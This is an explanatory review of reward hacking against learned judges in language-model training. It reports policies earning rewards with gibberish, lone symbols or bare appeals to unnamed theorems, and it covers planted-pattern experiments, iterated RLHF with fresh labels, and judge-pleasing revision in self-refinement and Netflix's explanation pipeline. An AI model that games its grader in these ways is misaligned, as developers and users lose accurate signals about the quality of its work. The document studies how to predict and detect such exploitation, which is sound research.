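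Huang and colleagues observed the same kind of failure when they trained the same starting policy against two judges, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and a copy of it fine-tuned to judge mathematics. On answers that a rule-based program had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its sensitivity from 0.49 to 0.62. But after about 450 steps of training against the fine-tuned judge, the policy's reward jumped while its answers, as labelled by GPT-4o, got worse. It had learned to write single symbols such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The policy trained against the less accurate original judge did not do this.

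The original judge had flaws too. In a separate test, it accepted 23.6% of answers made up of empty symbols, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned judge, and it accepted gibberish more often than the fine-tuned judge did. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the original judge, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same starting policy was strong enough to exploit the fine-tuned one.

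### How often a flaw earns a reward

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, offer a more specific explanation. Training can reinforce a bad pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure, which is the number of rewards it can expect to earn per training step at the start:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate on the pattern

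The next table shows two patterns from one of their runs, which had 256 responses per step. Both are assertions with no solution.

| Pattern | Share of the policy's responses | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that advanced algorithms confirm the answer | 2.16% | 61% | 3.37 | Step 50 |
| Claims that unspecified theorems prove the answer | 0.39% | 90% | 0.89 | Step 70 |

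The judge was more likely to accept the appeal to theorems, but the policy used the appeal to algorithms more than five times as often. Auditing the judge alone would have wrongly made the appeal to theorems look like the more urgent problem.

Lyu and colleagues sampled 200 answers every ten steps to determine when exploitation began. They counted answers that had a given pattern and that the judge accepted but the hidden checker marked wrong. They considered exploitation to have begun when the share of such answers was at least five percentage points above its starting level at two checks in a row. All the problems had whole-number answers, which avoids most of the formatting issues that make checking programs fail. The checker agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses, and the other five were correct answers that the policy had failed to put in the required box.

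### Planting patterns in the policy

The policy was Qwen2.5 1.5B, which almost never wrote these patterns on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 responses belonged to any of the study's 14 families of patterns. Even if a judge accepted all of them, the exposure would be below 0.03, so the researchers had to make the patterns more common.

Earlier work suggested that a small amount of training data would be enough. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied arithmetic puzzles that a model could either solve or pass by tampering with the test. The researchers collected solutions from a stronger model, kept those that passed, and found that 1.2% of these were cheats. Qwen2.5 7B did not learn to cheat with reinforcement learning alone, but when it was fine-tuned on this data first, it ended up cheating on more than 96% of puzzles. The cheats had entered the data by accident, because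 the filter relied on the same test that they defeated. Planting patterns deliberately is therefore less artificial than it may seem.

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned their policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the 14 patterns. They randomly divided the patterns into three groups and gave each pattern 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, depending on its group. Rotating these shares between the groups produced three starting policies, so a pattern could be rare in one policy and common in another while each judge's false-positive rate on it stayed the same.

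Before training, they sampled each policy 4,000 times on each set of prompts to measure how often it wrote each pattern, and tested each judge on 471 problems to measure how often it accepted these patterns. They recorded the resulting exposures as predictions. Each policy then trained for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as its only reward.

### Twelve runs with exploitation

The experiment had 36 main runs. Of these, 24 combined four judges with the three starting policies and a hard and an easy set of prompts. Another nine tested three more judges on hard prompts, and three were controls without planted patterns. Policies exploited the judge in 12 runs. The table shows how well different scores predicted the result. AUROC, calculated on the first 24 runs, measures how well each score separates exploited patterns from unexploited ones.

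| Score | Runs in which the first exploited pattern ranked highest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate on the pattern | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy writes the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Can't rank patterns | 0.379 |

Exposure has only a slightly higher AUROC than the false-positive rate, because both measures easily rule out the many patterns that the judge almost never accepts. Exposure's advantage is much clearer among the patterns that the judge does accept, which are harder to choose between. In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern the policy exploited ranked highest on the product of the two factors but not on either factor alone.

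Accuracy had an AUROC of 0.379, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Because the researchers counted lower accuracy as a sign of danger, this means that exploitation was more common where accuracy was higher. However, accuracy has the same value for all 14 patterns in a run. Recalculating with the single overall accuracy that the paper lists for each judge gives about 0.54, so the lower figure probably reflects differences between hard and easy prompts. In either case, accuracy was no use as a warning, though no policy exploited the specialised classifier xVerify, one of the most accurate judges.

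The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they began from only three starting policies. Six extra runs, each with its own starting policy, provide a stronger test. Each policy had just two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. In four runs, the judge accepted the higher-exposure pattern less often than the other pattern. In the other two, the policy wrote the higher-exposure pattern less often. The policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all six runs.

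Four more runs used a fixed rule to block one pattern, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. Exposure predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. Blocking the pattern that a policy had exploited in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps before the policy exploited another.

These results also help explain what Huang and colleagues saw. Their fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of the audit problems, compared with 13% for the original judge, a much larger difference than the averages for all empty symbols had suggested. On hard prompts, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge was still more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% compared with 93.3%.

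### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard prompts, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, rather than on easy prompts, which it had solved five to seven times. The judges accepted 14.7% of responses with planted patterns in each set, so they were no easier to fool on hard prompts.

The difference comes from the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rewards each answer relative to its group, as in the study by Liu and colleagues. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a prompt, each accepted answer receives

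advantage = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

An accepted answer gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, but 0.35 if the judge accepts seven. On a hard prompt, a lone "{" may be the only answer that earns a reward, so the algorithm reinforces it strongly. On an easy prompt, the judge also accepts several correct solutions, so the "{" gets a smaller advantage. Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard prompts and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. Each accepted exploit therefore carried about 2.6 times as much weight on hard prompts as on easy ones.

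Rejections also matter because they lower a pattern's probability. On average, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the group's other answers. A pattern with a false-positive rate of 61% easily meets that condition on hard prompts, but not on easy ones. This condition also explains the one wrong prediction among the runs with a blocked pattern. The pattern with the highest exposure never spread, and its false-positive rate was 30%, barely above the 26% of all answers that the judge accepted. A refined score that subtracts the average acceptance rate raised the AUROC to 0.993, although this was a secondary analysis.

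The hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most of the five models it tested cheated more in text games as the games became harder. Those models were not being trained during the tests, so group-normalised rewards can't have caused the increase, and difficulty may encourage exploitation in more than one way.

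### From first rewards to takeover

In the main runs, a pattern earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began. If the number were constant, the starting step would be inversely proportional to exposure, and the data came close to this:

step at which exploitation begins ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

For the appeal to advanced algorithms, which had an exposure of 3.37, the formula predicts that exploitation will begin at step 81, with a 90% range of 43 to 151. It began at step 50. In all six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation began early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, because rewards accumulated faster than in the main runs. Anyone using exposure to time human audits should allow for exploitation starting earlier than predicted.

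Exposure predicts only the first flaw, because training changes how often the policy writes each pattern. In the example above, the appeal to theorems began to spread 20 steps after the appeal to algorithms and had replaced it by step 300. Once the first pattern fills most groups, the average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's 61%. An alternative that the judge accepts 90% of the time then has an advantage, if the policy still writes it occasionally. In a second run with the same two patterns, the appeal to theorems had disappeared from the policy's answers, so the appeal to algorithms remained dominant. The false-positive rate therefore matters more later in training, but only among patterns the policy still writes.

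### Errors that repeat across prompts

A policy can give the same bracket or stock phrase as its answer to any problem. Most wrong answers can't be reused this way, which may explain why some judges that make many errors still train good policies. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted exactly one wrong answer to each problem, which kept its false-positive rate constant while the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

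When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, 2.5% of the accepted answers were wrong after training, down from about 13% at the start. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the average was 16%. One run out of ten, at 56%, inflated that average, but the median was 11%, still well above 2.5%. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on others. Training makes it less likely again if the checker rejects it there, which never happens to an answer accepted on every problem.

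Li and colleagues suggest that this could reconcile conflicting results from larger models. According to their summary, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that models trained with noise in up to 20% of verdicts performed within one point of those trained with clean verdicts. Such noise is random, so it gives a policy no consistent flaw to exploit. In the multiplication experiment, two corrections to the checker removed equally many errors but led to accuracies up to 38 points apart, depending on which errors they removed.

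Flaws in judges of open-ended writing may spread differently, since a flattering phrase can also appear in a good answer. In the study that rewarded self-praise, Wang and colleagues also tested bonuses for particular words, formats and blessings, for eight combinations of bonus and task in total. Policies exploited six of these, starting between steps 68 and 478. Within each task, exploitation began sooner when the rewarded feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones early in training. Ordinary learning may have made such features more frequent before the policy began to exploit them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other two features were too rare for the policy to discover, which fits the idea of exposure, but they did not test this directly.

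### A false-positive rate for each policy

Lyu and colleagues worked with one small policy, and their detectors recognised only the 14 known pattern families. A larger policy might find unlisted flaws, and planted patterns do not show how often such flaws arise naturally. Results may also differ between models of similar size. Khalifa and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated, even after fine-tuning on the data that led Qwen2.5 7B to cheat almost every time. A run of 300 steps is also short. Exploitation in the study by Huang and colleagues began at about step 450, so a pattern whose exposure is too low to cause trouble in 300 steps may still do so in a longer run.

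Within these limits, the experiments show that a judge's reliability as a source of rewards depends on the policy as well as the judge. For instance, Qwen3.6 35B, a judge released in 2026, accepted "{" on 84.7% of the audit problems and almost none of the other patterns. Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted that the starting policy that rarely wrote "{" would not exploit this judge within 300 steps.

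A judge's false-positive rate depends on the mix of bad answers, just as accuracy depended on the mix of short and long answers. If a judge accepts 61% of bad answers with a certain pattern and 3% of all others, its overall false-positive rate is 4.2% when the pattern makes up 2% of a policy's bad answers. If training raises that share to 80%, the rate becomes 49.4%, even though the judge would give every answer the same verdict as before.

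## Collecting new preferences after each round of training

Because training changes what the policy writes, many developers pause between rounds, ask people to compare the policy's latest answers, and retrain the judge on those comparisons. This practice predates chat assistants. Published accounts differ on how often to collect labels, whether to keep the old ones, and where to restart the policy from.

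### Labels collected during training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots to move and software agents to play Atari games without showing them the score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the one in which better things happened. The researchers fitted a judge to these choices while training the policy on the judge's scores.

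They asked for labels most often at the start. For the Atari games, the first 500 comparisons showed a policy that acted at random, and the rate of labelling then fell roughly as follows:

rate after T frames = starting rate × 5 million / (T + 5 million)

The labeling rate halves after 5 million frames and drops to a tenth after 45 million. The first 5 million frames, the next 10 million and the next 20 million each get about the same number of labels. The early labels give the judge a good start, and the later ones let it adapt when the policy reaches new situations. But contractors worked at uneven rates, and the researchers blame one contractor's departure from the schedule for a robot's irregular progress.

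To test whether timing mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained policies with all the labels collected at the beginning. The labels in this test came from the task's true reward, so none were wrong, but the policies still did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The judge had learned only part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part.

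The test probably overstates the danger for language models. The Atari agents began with random moves, so the early clips showed almost no skilled play. A language model already writes fluent answers before preference training begins, so labels on those answers are more useful for judging later ones.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

Five years later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described a similar routine for a chat assistant. Crowdworkers at Anthropic's request talked to models with 52 billion parameters and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The helpfulness data came in three parts:

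- 44,000 comparisons of replies from the starting model
- 52,000 comparisons of replies that an early judge had picked as the best of several, usually 16
- 22,000 comparisons of replies from trained policies, which the team updated roughly once a week for about five weeks

In each weekly round, the team added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new judge on all of them, and trained a new policy against that judge. The team often showed crowdworkers several policies at once, because a policy's answers become less varied with training.

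The researchers began these rounds because they believed their judges became less reliable at high scores, where there was little data. Such a judge is calibrated if people prefer the higher-scoring of two answers with probability 1/(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the difference in scores. The helpfulness judge was close to calibrated on ordinary test data, but it was less accurate on pairs in which both answers had high scores.

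Accuracy can fall in this way even if the judge is well calibrated. A calibrated judge that scores two answers at 3.0 and 3.2 should be right only 55% of the time, compared with 88% for scores of 1.0 and 3.0. Bai and colleagues give three reasons for the lower accuracy: pairs of good answers tend to have similar scores, the training data contains too few excellent answers, and excellent answers are harder to tell apart.

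Two other tests give better evidence of a problem. In one, the researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a judge on each half, and trained policies against one of them. The judges agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the judge that supplied the rewards gave the policy higher scores than the other did. Both judges learned from the same crowdworkers, so the test would not detect any mistake they shared.

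In the other test, crowdworkers compared versions of a policy from different points in training. The policy improved, but by much less than the judge's scores had predicted. Much of the gap came from the prompts, because the judge had scored single replies to prepared conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. When the researchers applied the judge to those same conversations, its predictions were considerably closer to the crowdworkers' preferences. Without this check, a team would have blamed the judge for the whole gap.

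The best evidence for collecting new labels comes from a controlled experiment with two policies, each trained against a judge that had learned from 44,000 comparisons. The first judge's comparisons were all of the starting model's replies. The second judge's were divided equally between the starting model's replies, replies selected by an early judge, and replies from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the benefit did not come simply from having more labels. Better labels may explain some of it, since the researchers suspect that the quality of their crowdworkers improved during the project. The result also can't be credited to the weekly rounds alone, because the mixture included those selected by the early judge.

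Collecting new labels also requires asking crowdworkers the right question. Some of the team's earlier policies recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. For harmful requests, crowdworkers had been choosing the more harmful of two replies, which taught the judge what to avoid but little about what a thoughtful answer would look like. More labels of that kind would not have filled the gap, and the researchers planned to ask for the best reply instead. The weekly rounds collected only helpfulness comparisons, so they did not update the judge's data on harmful requests.

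### Fourteen weekly batches for Llama 2

Meta did the same thing on a larger scale. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators supplied 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. Meta trained new judges as the data arrived and released five successive versions of the policy internally, about one for every three batches. Each pair of answers came from two different variants of the model. Meta also included both the new policy and its predecessor in the next round of labelling, so it could use the same human labels to compare the two.

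The Llama 2 paper justifies collecting new preferences every week by warning that a judge's accuracy can fall quickly if it doesn't see the latest policy's answers. It cites earlier work for this and doesn't measure the drop itself. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set, so it could have measured the drop by testing each week's judge on the next week's held-out comparisons. The published accuracy figures instead combine the test sets from all the batches.

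The researchers checked for over-optimisation by scoring the policies with a second judge, trained on public preference data. Its scores did not diverge from those of their own judges, and they suggest that the regular updates may have helped. But their own judges had also trained on public preference data, so the second judge could easily share their mistakes.

Other results in the same paper are less reassuring. GPT-4 preferred the latest policy to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, and Meta's judges favoured it by a wider margin. When people compared the largest model with ChatGPT on a different set of prompts, it won 36% of the comparisons and tied 31.5%, so it won 53% of those that weren't ties. The different prompts may explain some of the gap, but both kinds of judge seem to have overestimated the policy's lead.

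### Why agreement falls as a policy improves

The same data show that a judge's agreement is hard to compare from round to round, because the answers and prompts change. Annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen answer. As the policies improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good answers, so the share of pairs with little or no difference rose sharply. Prompts also became harder, partly by design.

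Judges are less accurate on close pairs. In the next table, the second column gives the accuracy of Meta's final helpfulness judge on helpfulness comparisons, and the other two give made-up shares for an early and a late batch.

| Annotator's preference | Judge's accuracy | Share of early batch | Share of late batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 30% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 20% |
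| Slightly better | 60.9% | 25% | 35% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 15% | 35% |
| Average accuracy | | 67.9% | 62.0% |

The average falls by six points although the judge is the same. A team could compare accuracy separately at each strength of preference, but annotators' standards may also change. After months of reading good answers, they may call a difference "slight" that they once called "significant".

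Bai and colleagues report a drop of this size. Their final judge was right on 74% of test comparisons from the starting model, 70% of those from replies picked by an early judge, and 67% of those from the weekly rounds. All three figures are for the same judge, so the drop doesn't show that the judge got worse over time. Accuracy may have fallen because the paired replies were closer in quality, as the researchers believe, or because the weekly rounds supplied less training data.

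Measuring how often people agree with each other on the same pairs helps to separate these explanations. Suppose that for every pair, a share p of people prefer the more popular answer. Two randomly chosen people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If the judge picks the more popular answer with probability a, it agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability ap + (1 − a)(1 − p).

| | Clear pairs (p = 0.85) | Close pairs (p = 0.65) |
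|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 74.5% | 54.5% |
| Judge that picks the popular answer 80% of the time agrees with a person | 71% | 59% |
| Judge that does so 70% of the time agrees with a person | 64% | 56% |

In the second row, the judge's agreement with people falls by 12 points when the pairs become closer, even though the judge hasn't changed. Close pairs also make a real decline in the judge's accuracy harder to detect. If its accuracy at finding the popular answer fell from 80% to 70%, its agreement with people would drop by seven points on clear pairs but only three on close ones.

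With g for the agreement between judge and person and h for the agreement between two people, solving the two equations for a gives

a = 1/2 + (g − 1/2) / √(2h − 1)

This correction removes about half of the decline that Stiennon and colleagues measured. Their judge's agreement with labellers fell from 69.7% on the imitation model's summaries to 62.3% on the trained policy's, while agreement between labellers fell from 70.8% to 60.4%. By the formula, the judge picks the summary most labellers prefer 81% of the time for the imitation model and 77% for the trained policy.

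But the second figure is very uncertain. If the drop in agreement between labellers were one standard error smaller, the judge's accuracy on the trained policy would be 71%, and if it were one standard error larger, 91%. The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally close, and it underestimates a good judge's accuracy when some pairs are closer than others. The formula is useful mainly as a warning that raw agreement can fall even if the judge hasn't become less able.

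The correction needs at least two people to label some of the same pairs in every round. *Llama 2* confirms that annotators agreed more often on distinct answers than on similar ones. In its final human evaluation, chance-corrected agreement among three annotators ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lower when the two models being compared won about equally often.

### Four rounds with a gold judge

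Anthropic and Meta could not continuously measure the true quality of their assistants because that would have required human labels throughout training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured it with a gold judge instead, as Gao and colleagues had. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The gold judge had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and most of the training judges 70 million. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a data set for simulating this kind of training.

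In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold judge marked the better one. The researchers fitted a new training judge to these labels, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty. They scored the policy with both judges every 300 steps on 2,000 other instructions. They varied three choices in this procedure and repeated nearly every arrangement with eight random seeds.

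| Choice | Options | Best or most robust option |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new judge | Latest round; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds with the size held constant | All rounds pooled |
| Judge that supplies rewards | Latest; average or lowest score from all rounds' judges; one judge with averaged parameters | Latest, trained on pooled labels |
| Policy at the start of a round | Original starting model; latest policy; a blend of the two | Original starting model |

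After one round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats from the starting model had negative gold scores. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept positive scores at those distances, however the researchers combined the labels. This held even when the judge learned from only the latest 1,000 labels. That judge had no more labels than the first one, so the improvement must have come from which answers the labels covered. Many of those answers came from a policy that had already trained against an earlier judge, and they would have included examples of what that judge overrated.

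Pooling raised gold scores further, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round, the pooled judge had four times as many labels as a judge trained only on new ones. When the researchers held the number of labels constant, mixing old and new labels was only slightly better than using new labels alone, so most of the advantage of pooling seems to come from having more labels. Wolf and colleagues did not train a judge on 4,000 labels from the starting model, so it is unclear how much four rounds of collection improve on one large collection.

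Christiano and colleagues instead trained their Atari judge only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight. The difference may come from how each team continued training its policy. The Atari policy never returned to its early random play, so old labels soon lost their relevance. A policy that restarts from the original model in every round passes through the same early answers again, so the old labels still apply. Bai and colleagues also pooled labels and retrained from scratch. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) did the same in a two-round experiment in which agents built towers.

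Combining judges from different rounds was no better than using the latest one when the judges had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, taking the average or lowest of their scores worked almost as well as pooling the labels. Running every earlier judge makes each round of training take more compute than the last, while pooling only increases the compute needed to train the judge.

### Policies that did not recover

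In the experiments, continuing from the latest policy was the riskiest choice, although it preserves what the policy has learned and restarting from the original model does not. Policies trained this way exploited the judge again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. New labels improved the judge, but by then the policies' answers had become so uniform that they rarely included a better one for the judge to reward.

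The blend was a compromise:

next start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous trained policy

Here the formula applies to the models' parameters, and η is between 0 and 1. Blended policies improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger judge, but runs that had badly over-optimised did not recover. A team that continues from its latest policy therefore needs to catch over-optimisation before the round ends, because labels collected afterwards may come too late to correct it.

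Even the best arrangement did not eliminate over-optimisation. Improvements shrank after the third round, and a small gap between the training judge's scores and the gold scores remained in the fourth. The distributions of the two judges' scores also diverged again late in every round, which was only partly visible in the average scores.

More rounds may not close the gap. The researchers note that repeated retraining settles on a stable judge under certain conditions. A judge is stable if training a policy against it and then retraining the judge on the policy's new answers would produce the same judge. One condition is that a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, because a slightly different reward can make a very different answer the best one.

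The number of useful rounds may differ with human labels. The gold judge is consistent on even the closest pairs, but people disagree more as the answers improve, so each later label would carry less information. The experiment also began with only 1,000 labels, and judges in the study by Gao and colleagues needed roughly 2,000 to do much better than chance, so some of the early improvement may have come simply from the judge getting enough data.

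### Using the judge for fewer steps

A developer can also limit how much training depends on the judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that learned mainly from rule-based rewards, such as checks of final answers, because successful training depends on a reliable reward. For tasks without a reliable signal, the researchers used human annotation to create examples for the model to imitate and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that the model received rewards from preference judges only in the second of two reinforcement-learning stages, for helpfulness and safety, after it had learned to reason from the rule-based rewards.

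This approach needs no new preference labels during training and gives the policy less time to find and repeat a flaw, but it gives up the improvements that later rounds brought in the other projects. The two methods can be combined, as Meta did. It collected new preferences every week, and until the fourth version of its policy it trained only on the answers that its judge scored highest. It then added a stage in which the policy learned directly from the judge's scores. Meta limited this stage to between 200 and 400 steps and decided when to stop from results on held-out prompts.

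But a few hundred steps can be too many. At 512 answers per step, a policy in Meta's added stage received about 100,000 to 200,000 rewards. The two judges that Bai and colleagues trained on separate halves of their data began to disagree within that range, after about 150,000 samples. In one run by Lyu and colleagues, the policy began exploiting the judge at step 50, after about 13,000 answers, because it already wrote a pattern that the judge wrongly accepted.

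## Weekly human review of a deployed judge at Netflix

Fresh human labels can also expose a judge's errors when nobody is training a model. Netflix's mobile app shows members short explanations of its recommendations, for example that a film is a warm holiday romance like one they have watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Olds and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company checks these explanations. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of them a week, too many for people to read, so AI judges decide which ones members may see. Each week, people review about 300 of the results.

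### Judges that accept, reject and advise

Each judge applies one criterion. It receives the explanation and some metadata about the two titles, and returns a pass or fail with a written reason. An explanation must pass every essential criterion before members can see it. If it fails, the model that wrote it receives the reason and tries again, up to three times. If it still fails, Netflix drops it. More than 75% of explanations eventually pass, as measured by the judges' verdicts rather than by human review.

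Netflix tuned the judges' instructions on about 900 human-labelled explanations, roughly 54% of them bad. Bad explanations are far rarer in production, so the judges' scores on this set do not show how much of the text that members see is faulty. In the tuning, Netflix gave specificity three times the weight of sensitivity, because showing members a bad explanation is worse than rejecting a good one, which only leads to another attempt.

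The tuning also rewarded judges for rejecting an explanation for the right reason, since a wrong reason would misguide the next revision. A second language model compared the judges' reasons with those of human raters, and it agreed with people on 98.6% of 300 pairs. As Kong and colleagues point out, comparing two reasons is easier than judging an explanation, so this figure does not show that the judges are as accurate.

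### Revising until the judge accepts

Revising a text until a judge accepts it is a mild form of optimisation against that judge, even though no model's weights change. As in best-of-n selection, each extra draft gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If the judge had a false-positive rate of 10%, its errors were independent and the revisions improved nothing, it would accept 34% of bad explanations within four drafts. Here the writer also receives the judge's reasons for rejecting each draft, which can help it fix the fault or merely find wording that the judge accepts.

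Both outcomes occurred in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), where language models revised 23 college application essays five times. The same model revised and judged the essays, and three people also rated each version. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. People found that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but other qualities levelled off or declined. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but human ratings rose in its later versions.

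The score inflation depended on what the judge could see. A copy of GPT-3.5 that read each essay without the earlier exchange gave scores close to human scores. The gap between the judge's scores and human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier versions. The Netflix judges' prompt contains only the current explanation and the metadata, which should make inflation less likely. Three revisions also leave little time for it to develop.

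However, a limit of three attempts doesn't fully prevent a model from exploiting the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system for improving prompts with the same limit. Its writing model kept a record of earlier objections, which Wahi warns can lead it to satisfy the grader without doing the task better. In one of Wahi's projects, an optimiser filled a model's explanations with vocabulary the judge rewarded. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model got no better at finding defects. That optimiser rewrote a prompt used for many cases, so it had more opportunity to exploit the judge than a model revising one short text three times.

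### Why revised explanations need their own sample

Netflix divides its weekly sample by whether it made the first draft of an explanation available to members, made a revised version available, or dropped the explanation. The revised group matters most for checking for over-optimisation because it contains the explanations that changed in response to the judge.

This example shows why a separate sample helps. Out of 10,000 first drafts, 1,000 are bad. The judge accepts 95% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones. One round of revision fixes half of the rejected bad drafts and doesn't change the quality of the other rejected drafts.

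| Explanations the judge accepted | Number accepted | Bad ones among them | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 8,650 | 100 | 1.2% |
| Revised, false-positive rate still 10% | 900 | 45 | 5.0% |
| Revised, false-positive rate up to 40% | 1,035 | 180 | 17.4% |

Revised explanations are bad more often than the rest, even if the judge is equally reliable on them, because more of their first drafts were bad. If revision also makes the writer better at getting bad explanations past the judge, the share of bad ones among revised explanations more than triples, but the share across everything members see rises only from 1.5% to 2.9%. A random sample of 300 accepted explanations would contain about 5 bad ones without this effect and 9 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. A sample of 100 revised explanations would show the effect more clearly, with about 5 bad ones without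 it and 17 with it.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) found that revising tables on a judge's feedback could severely damage individual tables while leaving average quality unchanged. Reviewers of revised explanations should therefore compare each one with its first draft and count how many got worse.

The dropped group shows how many good explanations the judges reject. It is also needed to measure specificity, the share of bad explanations that the judges reject, because it contains the ones they caught. The measured specificity depends on how many texts people review from each group. Suppose they find 2 bad explanations per 100 accepted first drafts, 14 per 100 accepted revisions and 60 per 100 dropped texts. With 100 from each group, the judges rejected 60 of the 76 bad explanations, a specificity of 79%. With 50, 50 and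 200, the same judges rejected 120 of 128, or 94%.

Netflix keeps the sampling plan the same each week, which makes the weeks comparable. The sample includes extra explanations for recently added titles, where Netflix expects the judges to become unreliable first. To estimate specificity for the whole system, Netflix would have to weight each group of explanations, including the one for new titles, by its real share of the total.

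### Two standard deviations below the average rater

At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority label becomes the reference label. Netflix then scores the judge and every rater against these labels on specificity, sensitivity and agreement about reasons. It raises an alert if, on any measure,

judge's score < average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

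A harder sample may make raters disagree more, which lowers the threshold, so the judge isn't penalised for cases that people also find hard. The table applies the rule to invented specificity scores, using the sample standard deviation.

| Scores of three raters | Average | Standard deviation | Alert if the judge scores below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87, 0.86, 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 0.90, 0.86, 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
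| 0.94, 0.86, 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 0.90, 0.86, 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

A judge that scored 0.75 would trigger an alert in the first two weeks but not in the last two. In the fourth week, a single careless rater lowers the threshold so far that the judge could miss more than half of the bad explanations without triggering an alert. Confusing guidelines could have a similar effect, because greater disagreement among raters lowers the threshold even when the explanations are no harder to judge.

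The rule can also fail to allow for hard explanations. Suppose each of three raters is the lone dissenter on a different 20% of the sample. They disagree about 60% of the explanations, yet each matches the majority on 80% of them. The standard deviation of their scores is zero, so the rule gives the judge no margin.

Three scores are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the true value is 0.04 and the scores follow a normal distribution, the estimate will fall between about 0.006 and 0.077 in 95% of weeks. The margin allowed to the judge would therefore vary from about 1 to 15 points by chance. Even a judge whose scores had the same distribution as the raters' and were independent of them would trigger an alert on a given measure in about 11% of weeks. Over five weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm on that measure would be 45%. More raters would make the threshold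 more stable, and an e-process would limit the build-up of false alarms.

### Raters who help set the answer key

Another flaw in the rule works against the judge. Each rater helps form the majority label that Netflix uses to score that rater, but the judge has no vote. Suppose that three raters and the judge are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. A rater disagrees with the majority only when the other two both choose the opposite label, so

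rater's agreement with the majority = 1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 84%

The majority itself is right 89.6% of the time, so

judge's agreement with the majority = 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 74%

The judge appears 10 points worse than the raters, even though the raters are no more accurate. It would have to be right about 93% of the time to match their 84%.

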